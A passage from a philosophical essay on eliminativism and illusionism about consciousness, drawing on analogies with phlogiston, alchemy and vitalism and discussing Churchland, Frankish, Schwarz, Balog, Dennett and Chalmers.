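The most interesting opponents Churchland considers are functionalists, who hold that what makes something a belief or a pain is its pattern of causes and effects, whatever it is made of. A mousetrap can be wood or plastic, as long as it catches mice. If beliefs are like that, it seems no discovery about neurons could show that there are no beliefs, because neurons are only one of the things beliefs could be made of. On this view, neuroscientists who replaced the concept of belief with one specific to brains would miss what a human might share with a Martian.

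Churchland answers with a story about alchemists. Many of them held that four spirits, called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, give materials their properties, so that metals shine and melt readily because of mercury. He imagines that people still held this theory when atomic chemistry was developed, and that an alchemist defended it by redefining its terms. To be "ensouled by mercury" now means only to be in a state in which a thing reflects light, melts when heated and combines with other things in the same state. The alchemist no longer has to believe in immaterial spirits, and no discovery about atoms can count against his theory, since he is describing a more abstract level. He can even claim to make gold, if anything that looks and behaves enough like gold counts as gold.

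Churchland sketches in one sentence how a chemist could defend phlogiston in the same way. In a fuller version, the chemist defines a substance as highly phlogisticated if it tends to burn when heated in air and to turn a calx into metal when the two are heated together. A substance is dephlogisticated if it tends to take on that condition from substances that have it. Charcoal and hydrogen are both highly phlogisticated by this definition, though they are made of different stuff. The chemist can reply that phlogistication is a functional state that many substances share. If someone objects that metals gain weight when they turn to calx, he can reply that the definition doesn't mention weight. He concludes that Lavoisier described the details of particular substances, that phlogiston chemists described what those substances have in common, and that the theory's remaining faults need only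 some tidying up.

Alchemists and phlogiston chemists can always define their terms functionally, whether or not their theories are any good. Churchland considers this a smokescreen that protects a false theory, and he suspects functionalists of doing the same for folk psychology. He says they could have defended any "haywire network of internal states" that tradition had happened to ascribe to people. So someone who defines a mental state functionally and finds something in the brain that satisfies the definition has not yet shown that he has reduced anything worth keeping.

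Phlogiston is a less clear example than alchemy, however. Churchland says that the things that burn and turn to calx have turned out to have no natural unity, but chemists do use a category close to the defender's. They class charcoal and hydrogen together as reducing agents, substances that give up electrons to others, and Schurz and Votsis think phlogiston chemists had partly found this pattern. So the defender would be right that there is a common pattern, but it wouldn't save Stahl's theory, because Stahl thought that one ingredient leaves both the burning log and the rusting nail, and no such ingredient exists. The new definition also doesn't explain why things burn, as phlogiston was meant to, because it makes a tendency to burn part of what "phlogisticated" means.

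Functionalists can reply that not all their definitions are so easy to satisfy. David Lewis treated ordinary mental terms as names for whatever fills certain causal roles, and if nothing comes close to filling a role, the state does not exist. Whether something fills the role depends on how people work inside, so research could show that nothing does. Churchland admits that Jerry Fodor, a leading functionalist, treats the best functional description of human beings as an empirical question. He also says that eliminative materialism is compatible with the idea that a mind is essentially a functional organization. He objects to the assumption that folk psychology describes that organization roughly correctly.

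This challenges the second step of the earlier argument, that everyone grants the functional analysis of the gene. They have good reason to grant it, since biologists had evidence that something plays that role and then found what it is. A type-A physicalist needs comparable reasons for his definition of experience. Nagel worried that such a definition would leave out how the experience feels. Churchland's worry is nearly the opposite, that a definition may preserve old mistakes by describing them abstractly. Neuroscientists could answer Churchland by finding that the brain is organized as the definition requires, but it is hard to see how that finding would answer Nagel.

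### Is experience a posit?

Chalmers objects to treating experience like a discarded substance because he considers it a datum, not a posit. He says a theorist who denies it "solves" the problem by "ducking the question". Experience would correspond to fire, whose existence Lavoisier never denied, rather than to phlogiston.

This objection is much stronger against Rorty than against the Churchland of 1981. It is at least plausible that people believe in beliefs partly because beliefs explain behaviour, which a scientist might explain differently, but much less plausible that someone with toothache believes in the ache because it explains why he is holding his jaw. Rorty partly anticipated this point in a note, where he says that nothing philosophically interesting happens when scientists drop something they had only inferred, such as the epicycles of old astronomy. They lose only a supposed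 explanation, and what it was meant to explain remains. By that standard, phlogiston is a poor model for sensations, since chemists mostly inferred it, and demons are a better one, since the witch-doctors say they see them.

Eliminativists reply that theory shapes introspective reports as well. Churchland describes introspection as a learned habit of responding to one's inner states with certain concepts. If the concepts are bad, the reports will be too. Ancient people were certain they saw the starry sphere of the heavens turn each day, and a person who is certain that he introspects beliefs may be equally mistaken.

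The philosopher Kurt Baier argued against physicalism on the ground that people cannot be wrong about their own pains. Rorty rejects this idea. He imagines a time when physiologists have a very good theory of pain. Jones burns himself and winces, and a machine shows the usual pain process in his brain, but he sincerely says that he feels no pain. He may have misjudged his sensation, or he may never have quite learned which sensations people call "pain". Rorty thinks that nothing could settle which, and that others would be right to override Jones's report if it clashed with a well-supported theory. He says that calling people infallible about their pains would then be an "empty compliment".

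These arguments show that people can be wrong about their experiences, and critics should concede it. But thermometers can be wrong too, and physicists still have to explain temperature. If Jones is wrong about one burn, it doesn't follow that nobody has ever been in pain. Much experimental work on the unreliability of introspection, beginning with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, is limited as evidence in a similar way. Nisbett and Wilson found that people are often wrong about why they judged or acted as they did, which is different from being wrong that they feel anything.

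The ancient astronomers are a better example for the critic than for Churchland. They were wrong that the heavens are a turning sphere, but the stars do change their positions in the sky through the night, because the earth rotates. Likewise, the witch-doctor saw no demon, but something was happening that he took for one. In both cases, correcting the description still left something to explain. An eliminativist about experience could argue that people misdescribe their toothaches, but he would then have to say what is left to explain. The critic will say that how the toothache seems to the person who has it is left, and that this is exactly what the critic meant by experience.

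The eliminativist can reply that for something to seem painful is only for the person to judge that it is. Irvine and Sprevak note that someone who denies that there are felt qualities need not deny that people have judgements and beliefs about them. But this reply uses beliefs, so a philosopher who also accepts Churchland's conclusion will have to restate it in terms of whatever replaces them. Rorty exempted thoughts from his theory, so he could give the reply unchanged. It is therefore hard to eliminate both beliefs and sensations, though this is no argument against eliminating either one alone.

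### From a false theory to a missing thing

Even if folk psychology is as bad a theory as Churchland says, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Irvine and Sprevak, drawing on work by Ron Mallon and colleagues, set out the usual argument for that conclusion. To be a belief, a thing must satisfy the description that folk psychology gives. Folk psychology is false, so nothing satisfies that description, and therefore there are no beliefs. The first step is a theory of reference, which is a theory of what makes a word stand for something. It implies that "belief" refers to whatever fits the description, or to nothing if nothing fits.

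Lycan rejected this step, though he was quite willing to find out that people had been wrong about a great deal. He leaned towards the causal-historical theory of reference, on which a word like "tiger" picks out the kind of animal that people were in contact with when they came to use it, even if much of what they believed about tigers was false. If "belief" works like that, psychologists might discover that beliefs have only a few of the features that common sense ascribes to them, and the discovery would still be about beliefs.

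Stich had been one of the best-known critics of belief, and his 1983 book is subtitled *The Case Against Belief*. He changed his mind in the 1990s when he looked at this step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that nobody has a principled way to say how far a theory must be from the truth before its terms refer to nothing. The usual examples suggest that there is no simple rule. Physicists greatly changed their account of light without concluding that there is no light, but doctors who changed their account of strange behaviour concluded that there are no demons. If Stich is right, the question whether beliefs exist may have no clear answer even once psychology is complete. That would be equally awkward for philosophers who say that beliefs certainly exist and for those who say that they don't.

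Whether "phlogiston" refers to anything can depend on which theory of reference we accept. On the descriptive theory, it refers only to something that fits Stahl's description, so it refers to nothing. On the causal-historical theory, it refers to whatever was mainly responsible for the burning he was trying to explain. That may be oxygen, in which case Lavoisier discovered what phlogiston is. Hardly anyone accepts this second result, which suggests that the causal-historical theory can make elimination too hard, just as the descriptive theory can make it too easy.

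The same choice comes up with experience. Some philosophers describe felt qualities as private, impossible to put into words and known without any chance of error, and an eliminativist can argue that nothing fits this description. But a realist can pick out experience by examples, such as the feel of silk or the taste of raspberries, and say that she means whatever these have in common. Refuting the description then doesn't refute her claim, so the eliminativist has to argue that the examples themselves are misleading, as illusionists do. This is a legitimate argument to try, because people can also be wrong about what they point to, as the witch-doctor is when he points to the corner where he sees the fat red demon.

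## Illusionism: explaining why experience seems to exist

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares theories of consciousness to reactions to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. If a performer seems to bend a spoon by thought alone, some people may conclude that physics needs new forces, others may look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism, and others will conclude that it was a trick and try to work out how it was done. Similarly, dualists think that experience calls for an addition to physics, and most physicalists think that existing science can explain it. Frankish thinks both are mistaking an illusion for something real, and that scientists should find out how the illusion works. He calls this view illusionism.

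Illusionists accept that people have toothaches, but deny that experiences have phenomenal properties, the felt qualities that would make an experience like something to have. A person with a toothache is in a state that registers damage, holds her attention and makes her want a dentist, and she can tell by introspection (attending to her own mind) that she is in it. Frankish thinks that introspection simplifies this state, so that many of its physical features appear to her as one simple feel. He calls these features "quasi-phenomenal" properties and holds that introspection misrepresents them as phenomenal.

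Many physicalists accept a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They say that the hurt of a toothache is real and physical, but that people are wrong to think of it as private, indescribable or known without any chance of error. Frankish doubts that this view is stable. He asks what is left of the hurt without these features. If it is only whatever makes people judge that they hurt, the physicalist already agrees with him. If it is something more, the physicalist has to say what it is and how it could be physical.

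Frankish himself uses comparisons with conjuring, which suit his view better than the phlogiston analogy does. Once Lavoisier had explained burning, he did not have to explain why phlogiston had seemed to exist, because it was only a posit. The hurt of a toothache does not seem to be a posit, so an illusionist has to explain why a toothache seems to hurt as well as what it does.

### From a mistaken theory to a lasting illusion

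Rorty thought that people could in principle stop believing in sensations, as they had stopped believing in demons. Kammerer (2021), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, classes him and Feyerabend as probable "theoretical eliminativists", who trace the belief in felt experience to a bad theory. Illusionists instead compare the belief to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, an illusionist with toothache expects it to go on seeming to hurt.

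Illusionists also do not need to reject the rest of everyday psychology. Frankish accepts that beliefs exist, so he can say that people falsely believe their experiences have phenomenal properties.

Frankish also doesn't want people to stop talking about how things feel. He imagines Lucy coming out of *King Lear* and saying that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional agony, not the actor's gestures, which were not heart-breaking in themselves. It would be silly to correct her by saying that there was only an actor on the stage. Frankish thinks everyday talk about the feel of experience works like this, except that most people are like theatregoers who take the play for real life.

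Illusionists answer the objection that experience is a datum by accepting a weaker datum, that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties. They describe this seeming without appealing to phenomenal properties, in terms of what people's brains represent and what people are therefore disposed to judge and say. Frankish argues that anyone who insists on a stronger datum, one that no theory could overturn, must say that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, with no intermediate step that could introduce error. He thinks direct acquaintance would not help, because people have to represent an experience to think or talk about it, and representations can be wrong, so their thoughts about the experience would still not be certain.

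The philosopher Philip Goff replied that data do not have to be certain. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to critics, grants this and says that illusionists are happy to argue on those terms. Goff's point seems right, and it makes the dispute more ordinary, because the existence of felt pain can be a very well-supported datum that a strong enough argument could still overturn.

### Two arguments for the illusion

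Frankish's main argument uses features of phenomenal properties that dualists stress. These properties seem to resist physical explanation, and only the person having the experience can detect them. Frankish says that when anything else has these features, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.

Suspecting an illusion when we can't explain something is good advice about spoon-benders, but it is doubtful as a general rule. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain how the sun had shone for as long as geologists thought it had, and they did not conclude that sunlight was an illusion. The rule is more persuasive for things that only one person can detect, because nobody else can check them. A realist will answer that people with a toothache can know they are in pain without anyone else checking.

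Chalmers set out another argument in 1996 without accepting it. If psychologists could fully explain why people believe in flying saucers without mentioning any flying saucers, that would be a reason to distrust the belief. Many dualists accept that physical processes in the brain cause everything people say, including what they say about their experiences. A zombie with a bad tooth would complain just as a person would, and for the same physical reasons. So it seems that people would believe toothache hurts whether or not it did.

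Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, answers this as a physicalist who believes in felt experience. If the hurt of toothache is a brain process, a full neural explanation of why people believe in it may well include the hurt, described in neural terms. This reply seems correct. The illusionist argument is a problem for a dualist who thinks that experience has no effects, but a type-B physicalist can accept whatever neuroscientists discover about the belief and still think it is true.

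### The meta-problem

In 2018 Chalmers named the general version of the illusionist's task the meta-problem of consciousness. It is the problem of explaining why people think that consciousness poses a hard problem. For example, people say that experience does not seem physical, or that a robot might lack it. Chalmers wanted an explanation in "topic-neutral" terms, which do not mention consciousness. He is not an illusionist, and dualists also need an answer, since they agree that people say these things.

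According to Balog, the answer he found most promising was that the brain uses simplified models of its own states. These models leave out the mechanisms, so a person relying on them would seem to know certain qualities immediately and would not see how those qualities relate to neurons. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a similar theory. He thinks the brain tracks its own attention with a rough sketch, in which attending to an apple appears as a kind of ghostly mental possession of the apple. He prefers to call this sketch a useful caricature, since attention is real and the sketch helps the brain control it.

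### Schwarz's snake in the grass

Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, offers a more detailed answer. He begins with the problem that an animal with an internal model of its surroundings has to update the model when something stimulates its senses, but different causes can produce the same stimulus. A red surface in white light can affect the eye just as a white surface in red light does, and a crooked stick in the grass can look just like a snake.

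The animal should not always draw the same conclusion from the same stimulus. Suppose it put a snake-like stick in a patch of grass yesterday and comes back to check that the stick is still there. When it gets the snake-or-stick stimulus, it should conclude that it is seeing the stick, even if the stick is gone and a snake has crawled into its place. Another animal that gets the same stimulus in a place full of snakes should run.

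Suppose, for illustration, that a stick and a snake would each produce the stimulus 80 per cent of the time, and bare grass 1 per cent of the time. The animal that left the stick starts out 90 per cent confident that there is a stick, 9 per cent that there is only grass, and 1 per cent that there is a snake. It multiplies each figure by the chance of getting the stimulus in that case, which gives 0.72, 0.0009 and 0.008. It then divides each result by their total and becomes about 99 per cent confident that there is a stick. An animal in snake country might start out 20 per cent confident that there is a snake, 1 per cent that there is a stick, and 79 per cent that there is only grass. By the same method, it becomes about 91 per cent confident that there is a snake.

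To do anything like this, the animal must register the stimulus itself before it draws any conclusion about snakes. Engineers who build artificial systems usually handle this by adding what Schwarz calls sensor variables. A variable, such as the distance to the nearest tree, is a part of the model that can take different values. A sensor variable takes its value directly from the stimulus, whatever the rest of the model contains. Adjustable, probabilistic links connect it to the variables for trees and snakes.

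The sensor variables are separate from all the variables for physical things. Our ancestors' models were far too crude to represent a stimulus as what it physically is, a pattern of electrical and chemical events in the animal's nerves, and doing so would be wasteful even for a more sophisticated animal. So if an animal doesn't know whether its nerves are releasing glutamate (a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other), it will not learn this from a stimulus that involves glutamate release.

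Schwarz argues that this arrangement would make an intelligent animal feel puzzled in the same way people do, even in a purely physical world. Whenever something stimulated its senses, it would become certain of something that neither followed from nor ruled out any physical description it could give, because the sensor variables are independent of the others. If it learned to talk, it would probably say that it had direct knowledge of a special kind of fact that only happened to accompany the physical facts. It would find zombies conceivable, and might wonder what it is like to be a bat.

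The real process must be more complicated, because eyes take in so much. Schwarz considers an eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light. The number of possible patterns is a one followed by a million zeros, too many for any brain to store a separate response to each. So the visual system first reduces the pattern to edges, shapes, movements and colours, and the sensor variables record the result. He suspects that the brain then reuses some of these features to describe objects, which would explain why redness seems to be spread over the surface of a tomato.

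Schwarz calls the sensor variables an "imaginary" dimension of the model, by analogy with imaginary numbers, because their function is to help update the rest of the model, not to describe anything in the world. He thinks that no special properties correspond to them, but that people still speak truly when they say they are in pain. He imagines a community of purely physical beings who have a sentence for the setting their sensor variables take when they burn their fingers. When Bob, a member of this community, burns his fingers and says the sentence, he is in exactly the state in which the rules of his language allow him to say it. Schwarz is therefore inclined to call the sentence true, although it does not describe any extra fact. In a blog post on the paper, also called *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, he adds that people should not try to stop having such beliefs, because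 without them their brains could no longer learn from their senses.

This explains why experience seems both certain and independent of physics, but it does less to explain why toothache seems to *hurt*. Balog imagines yogis who can think about some of their own brain states just by being in them, and who admit that they have no idea what kind of states these are. She made up the yogis to answer Chalmers, but Schwarz's animal seems to be in much the same position, certain that it is in *this* state again and unable to say what the state is physically. Yet the yogis aren't tempted to say that the state has a special felt nature. Frankish makes a similar point against other physicalists. He says that if people thought of their experiences only as a bare "something", they would have no trouble believing it was physical. The difference between the yogis and us may lie in the richness of what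 our senses record, or in the way pain is tied to damage, but someone would have to show this.

### Is a seeming itself an experience?

Many philosophers think that no account of this kind could succeed, because seeming to have an experience is already having one. If a stick looks like a snake, there is no snake, but there is still the appearance of one. On this view, a toothache that only seems to hurt does hurt, because the appearance of pain is itself painful.

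In Balog's version of the objection, the illusionist has to say something like "I am aware of this pain, but this pain does not exist". She thinks that when a person attends to a pain and thinks "this", the pain is part of the thought, so the thought could not occur without it. She compares this to Descartes's argument that he could not be wrong about whether he was thinking.

Frankish replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "seem". If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels like pain, then seeming to be in pain is the same as being in pain. Illusionists mean instead that the person represents herself as being in pain. A representation can be false, as when a map shows an island that does not exist, and it need not have the features it represents, just as the map need not be surrounded by water. The objection does not refute Frankish, since it uses "seem" in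 a sense he rejects. But Balog could reply that he is not describing what she notices when she has a toothache, and he has not shown that she is wrong.

She also argues that experience is unlike phlogiston or ghosts. When people believe in a thing that does not exist, we can usually say what appearances misled them. Chemists, for example, saw flames and took them for something escaping from the wood. But a person's concept of her own pain is a concept of an appearance, so there is no further appearance to mislead her. Frankish can answer that a faulty representation could mislead her without any felt appearance.

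He then has to explain how people can represent a felt quality if nothing has ever had one. People could form the idea of a unicorn from horses and horns without ever seeing one, but there seems to be nothing from which to build the idea of how pain feels. In *Illusionism's discontent*, her earlier reply to Frankish, Balog argues that illusionists must either rely on a miracle to connect these concepts to properties that nothing has or conclude that the concepts are meaningless "mental junk".

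Frankish suspects that the concepts are less simple than they seem. He notes that people with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but do not find them unpleasant, which suggests that the ordinary concept of pain has an emotional part that can be separated from the rest. He admits that his account is only a sketch, and says that realists have not explained acquaintance either. He is right on both points, but this still seems to be the weakest part of illusionism, since a chemist who gave up phlogiston could easily explain how people had come by the idea.

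### Why the illusion is so hard to shake

Kammerer is an illusionist, but he thinks other illusionists have underestimated how strange their view is. He finds it hard to imagine as well as hard to believe. People can easily accept that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal. He would find it very hard to believe that he has no hands, but he can easily imagine it by picturing himself hallucinating them. When he tries to imagine that he only seems to have an experience of red, he can't form a clear idea of what he is supposed to imagine.

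He allows that people can make mistakes about their experiences. In an example he takes from Derk Pereboom and Christopher Hill, fraternity members initiating a newcomer blindfold him and tell him they are about to cut his throat with a razor. The newcomer feels something on his skin and judges that he is in pain, then realises it is only the cold of an icicle. It is easy to understand that the newcomer misjudged what he felt. But an illusionist needs a case in which everything seems to someone exactly as it does in pain while he feels no pain at all, and that is much harder to understand.

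Kammerer's explanation is that people introspect using an innate, unconscious theory of the mind. According to this theory, things appear to a person because something inside her resembles them. For Julie, to have an experience of a red rose is to be affected inwardly in the way that most resembles a red rose being there. She can be affected this way when there is no rose, and then her experience misleads her. But suppose an experience of a red rose falsely appears to her. She would have to be affected in the way that most resembles having that experience, and nothing resembles having it as much as actually having it. So, by the unconscious theory, she has the experience, and it was not an illusion.

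If people think with such a theory, illusionism will strike them as incoherent whether or not it is true. Kammerer offers this only as a possible explanation. He points out that innate ideas about the physical world can also be wrong, such as the idea that a thrown ball is kept moving by a force inside it. His account would weaken the argument that illusionism must be false because it sounds absurd. It gives no reason to think illusionism is true, since the unconscious theory could be right on this point even if it is wrong about a lot else.

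### Who finds experience puzzling?

The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to many people who have never heard of the illusion. The philosopher Pete Mandik doubts that experience produces any comparable effect. He says that few people outside philosophy departments find anything inexplicable when they look into their own minds, and that most would call their experiences ordinary. Frankish replies that people do find experience puzzling once they have met a few familiar ideas, such as that colours are in the mind, and that children come up with some of these themselves. He compares this puzzlement to a probability puzzle that fools nearly everyone, but only once they know a little about probability.

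Some evidence supports Mandik. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. In one story the robot picked out a red box when told to, and in another it let go of a box that gave it an electric shock. Philosophers tended to deny that it saw red or felt pain, while the others tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. So people without philosophical training, unlike philosophers, don't seem to have grouped seeing red and feeling pain together as states with a felt quality that a simple robot would lack. Rodrigo Díaz tested Chalmers's assumption more directly in 2021 and also found that the sense of a special problem is far from universal.

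Illusionism is uncommon among philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers, about 62 per cent of those who answered the question on the hard problem of consciousness accepted or leaned towards the view that there is one, and about 30 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. On consciousness itself, 33 per cent favoured functionalism, 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the view that experiences are identical to brain states, and only 4.5 per cent eliminativism, the option closest to Frankish's view.

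If lay people do not share the puzzle, illusionists have less to explain, but their claim that there is an illusion is also weaker. They may have to say that people have a rough picture of their own minds, and that philosophers draw a false conclusion from it. That would move them back towards the older view that the error is theoretical.

### Inflating the concept

Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, objects that illusionists refute a view of consciousness that nobody has to hold. Arguments of this kind can be good. For example, ghosts would have to be immaterial and nothing is immaterial, so there are no ghosts. But someone who says that real heroes have no moral faults, and that everyone has some, hasn't shown that there are no heroes. Schwitzgebel thinks illusionists make the same mistake when they assume that experience would have to be private, irreducible or impossible to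 be wrong about, and then deny that anything has these features. He compares them to a sixteenth-century astronomer who concludes from Copernicus's work that the earth does not exist, because the earth is by definition the motionless centre of the universe.

He accepts part of the blame on behalf of realists, who often combine the claim that experience obviously exists with the claim that it has some disputed feature. To avoid this, he defines consciousness by example, as the obvious property that pains, emotions, vivid mental images and visual experiences share and other things lack.

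Frankish welcomed the definition and said that illusionists could accept it too. On his view, the examples are alike in making people judge that they have phenomenal properties, so the definition is too thin to conflict with illusionism. Schwitzgebel answered that he could not see why. They seem to agree that something fits the definition, but it is unclear whether they disagree about anything else.

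### A quarrel over a word?

Illusionists and type-B physicalists both believe that everything is physical. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau argue that the two views differ only over whether a physical state could count as conscious. They think the word "conscious" is too vague to settle this.

Brown and Papineau compare the dispute between illusionists and type-B physicalists with two older cases. Early astronomers thought that the stars were fixed to great spheres that turned around the earth. When their successors found that there were no spheres, they still believed in stars. But when physicists found that heat is not a fluid, they said that there was no caloric. Illusionists treat consciousness like caloric, and type-B physicalists treat it like the stars. Brown and Papineau argue that neither comparison is more correct than the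 other, because astronomers and physicists could each have made the opposite choice without getting any fact about the world wrong.

They explain how such vagueness can go unnoticed. Every atom has a nucleus, so chemists have never needed to decide whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means. If they found that the particles they call atoms had none, they would have to choose between saying that atoms lack nuclei and saying that there are no atoms, and their earlier use of the word would not determine which was right. Similarly, most people used to assume that experiences are not physical, so they had no reason to decide whether this was part of what "conscious" meant.

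An illusionist might reply that people are strongly inclined to think of experience as non-physical, so being non-physical must be part of the concept of experience. Brown and Papineau answer that people were once strongly inclined to think that the stars went round the earth on fixed spheres, but this didn't settle whether the spheres were part of what "star" meant.

This fits the history of phlogiston, which chemists could have gone on identifying with hydrogen. If Brown and Papineau are right, physicalists who ask whether experience is like phlogiston are partly asking how they should use a word. But this diagnosis applies only to people who agree that everything is physical. A dualist who says that Mary learns about a new feature of the world disagrees with both sides about what exists.

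Even between physicalists, the meaning of "conscious" may be less open than they suggest. They say that people generally assumed experience was not physical. But if lay people do not find experience very different from other things, as Mandik suspects, then ordinary use gives little support to Frankish's demanding sense of the word and more to Schwitzgebel's modest one.

### Would it still matter if people suffer?

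Balog thinks that illusionism is dangerous as well as false. She imagines Zombie-Mary, who knows everything about human brains but has never felt anything, and argues that she could not understand why pain is bad. If illusionists are right, Balog says, we are all like Zombie-Mary, and people who came to believe this would care less about one another. She cites a study in which people were more reluctant to harm a creature the more they thought it could have experiences. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that illusionists offer a different account of what pain is and do not deny that people suffer, just as biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force did not deny that people are alive. He says pain is bad because it seizes a person's attention, disrupts her thoughts and makes her desperate for relief. Kammerer describes Piotr, who wakes every night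 to an hour of agony in which he cannot move, and who has forgotten it by morning. Most people would say that this hour is terrible because of how it feels, and Kammerer thinks that illusionists who agree may have to revise some of their values. Frankish asks us to take away not only Piotr's movements but also his distress, his fear and his wish for it to stop. He doubts that he can imagine what would remain, and it does not seem to him worse than having all those reactions without the felt quality. This is persuasive about the distress, though a realist will say that distress is itself something felt. Balog's study is weak evidence against Frankish, because it links people's concern for a creature to how much experience they think it has, and he does not doubt that an injured, whimpering dog is in pain.

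## Life and the vital spirit

Many biologists and philosophers used to accept vitalism, the view that living things contain a vital force that ordinary matter lacks. Physicalists often cite its collapse as a reason to expect that the mystery of experience will go away too. Biologists still believed in life after they gave up the vital force, just as chemists still believed in fire after they gave up phlogiston.

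*Vitalism* (Ariew and da Silva, 2022) describes two strands of the view. The first holds that some activities of organisms do not result from the laws of physics and chemistry. The second holds that nobody can explain those activities without appealing to a distinct force. Vitalists disagreed about what the extra thing was. According to *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?* (LaPorte, 2008), the anatomist Xavier Bichat and the chemist Justus Liebig believed in natural forces, comparable to gravity, that arise from the way living matter is organized. Others believed in an immaterial principle.

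### Half an egg, a whole larva

In 1891, the German embryologist Hans Driesch found some of the best evidence for vitalism. He was following up an experiment by Wilhelm Roux, who thought that a fertilized egg divides its hereditary material among its cells, so that each cell gets only what it needs to form its own part of the body. Roux killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. This is what one would expect if an embryo is a machine whose parts have fixed roles from the start.

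Driesch used sea urchins because hard shaking can separate the first two cells of their embryos. Many died, but some single cells survived. At first, as Roux would have predicted, each divided as if it were still half of an embryo and formed a hemisphere of cells, open on one side. Driesch expected to find half-larvae the next day. Instead, the hemispheres had closed into hollow balls, which swam about and grew into whole larvae, smaller than usual. He later grew whole larvae from single cells of four-cell embryos too.

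Driesch spent most of the 1890s looking for a mechanical explanation before he decided that there could not be one. His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine is a particular arrangement of different parts in space.
2. Each of the first two cells can build a whole larva, so if a machine directs development, each cell must contain a complete one.
3. But the two cells came from one egg, and nobody can divide a machine in two and get two complete machines.
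4. So whatever directs development is not a machine.

Driesch called this non-mechanical factor "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. He thought it directed development by holding back some of the chemical processes possible in the embryo and letting others go ahead. He did not think of it as a force or a kind of energy.

The mistake is in the third step. A steam engine sawn in half no longer works, but a cell copies its DNA before it divides, so both new cells have a complete set. Cells in an embryo become different because they contain different mixtures of other chemicals and get different signals from their neighbours, and these affect which genes they use. A sea urchin's egg has a chemically distinct top and bottom. Its first two divisions both run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets some of everything. The third division separates top from bottom, and if the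 top half of the embryo is removed after that, it forms a ball of cells with no gut. Roux got his result because he had left the dead cell attached. When later embryologists removed it, the surviving frog cell could form a whole embryo.

Driesch was right that Roux's machine could not do what sea urchins do, but he wrongly concluded that no machine could, because he had considered only the kinds of machine he knew.

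### Why urea did not end vitalism

Many chemistry textbooks say that Friedrich Wöhler ended vitalism in 1828 by making urea, a substance found in urine, without a living body, but LaPorte explains that chemists at the time were harder to convince. The textbook story dates back at least to 1843, when the chemist Hermann Kopp wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic substances. Jöns Jakob Berzelius, the leading Swedish chemist, suggested instead that urea was not fully organic. Another worry was that Wöhler had made one of his ingredients, a cyanate, from animal horn, so life might still have been necessary at an earlier stage. Hermann Kolbe addressed this in 1845 by making acetic acid from purely inorganic materials.

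Vitalists responded by narrowing their claims. Decades after Wöhler's experiment, Louis Pasteur was still arguing that fermentation requires living organisms. Eduard Buchner disproved this in 1897 by fermenting sugar with juice pressed from yeast. Driesch's argument was about how embryos develop, which chemists could not settle by making urea or any other single substance.

Vitalism declined slowly, as biologists found other explanations for what the vital force was supposed to do. Biochemists found the enzymes that carry out fermentation, digestion and respiration. Geneticists found how parents pass on their traits, and embryologists could then look in the genes for what controls development.

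LaPorte points out that few biologists followed Driesch even when nobody could say what directed development. Peter and Jean Medawar rejected vitalism, yet wrote in 1983 that biologists were far from fully understanding development. Presumably biologists could reject vitalism without that understanding because Driesch's entelechy was of so little use to them. If entelechy does whatever an embryo needs, it is compatible with almost any result.

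### Dennett's imaginary vitalist

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) argues against Chalmers by analogy with vitalism. He imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are only the easy problems of life. The vitalist says these may take another century to solve, but the really hard problem is life itself. The vitalist adds that he can imagine something that does all these things without being alive.

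Dennett replies that the vitalist is wrong about what he can imagine. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is making a conceptual mistake. Dennett asks why it is not the same mistake to say that all the functions of the brain have been explained but experience has not. Chalmers says that explaining the functions leaves a further question open, but Dennett thinks this merely restates Chalmers's claim.

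Dennett also imagines a neuroscientist called Crock, who says he has explained nearly everything about vision except perception, meaning the analysis and understanding of what the eyes take in. Brain scientists used to make this mistake, as if the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the brain and analysis began there. In fact it begins in the retina. Anyone who leaves perception until last has misunderstood how vision works and has created a hard problem that does not exist. Dennett thinks it is the same mistake to leave the redness of red until last.

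Dennett's third example is cuteness. Chalmers suggests that experience may be a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge, and Dennett says a "cutist" could suggest the same about cuteness. The cutist can argue that some things are obviously cute, though it is hard to say why, and can even claim to imagine somebody who functions exactly like a cute person but isn't cute. Dennett considers cutism worse than vitalism, because vitalists at least wanted to explain things that other people could describe independently, such as reproduction and metabolism. He says Chalmers needs independent evidence of that kind before he adds experience to physics.

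Chalmers has a good answer about cuteness, which separates the features and behaviour of the cute thing from people's judgements and experiences when they see it. If a zoologist has explained a puppy's big eyes and a psychologist has explained why people want to pick it up, the only thing left that might be puzzling is how it feels to find the puppy cute. So cuteness seems puzzling only because experience is. Dennett's request for independent evidence returns to the dispute over data and posits. The request is fair only if experience is a posit, and Chalmers replies that he did not introduce experience to explain something else.

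Dennett also argues more directly, from introspection. He finds in his own mind delights and dismays, an inability to think about more than a few things at once, and an ability to be moved to tears by a memory. He regards all of these as functions or dispositions to perform functions, and says that if we subtract them, nothing is left to wonder about. Chalmers replies that delight is not obviously just a function, and that the list leaves out the most obvious things, such as the experience of emotion and the way the visual field looks.

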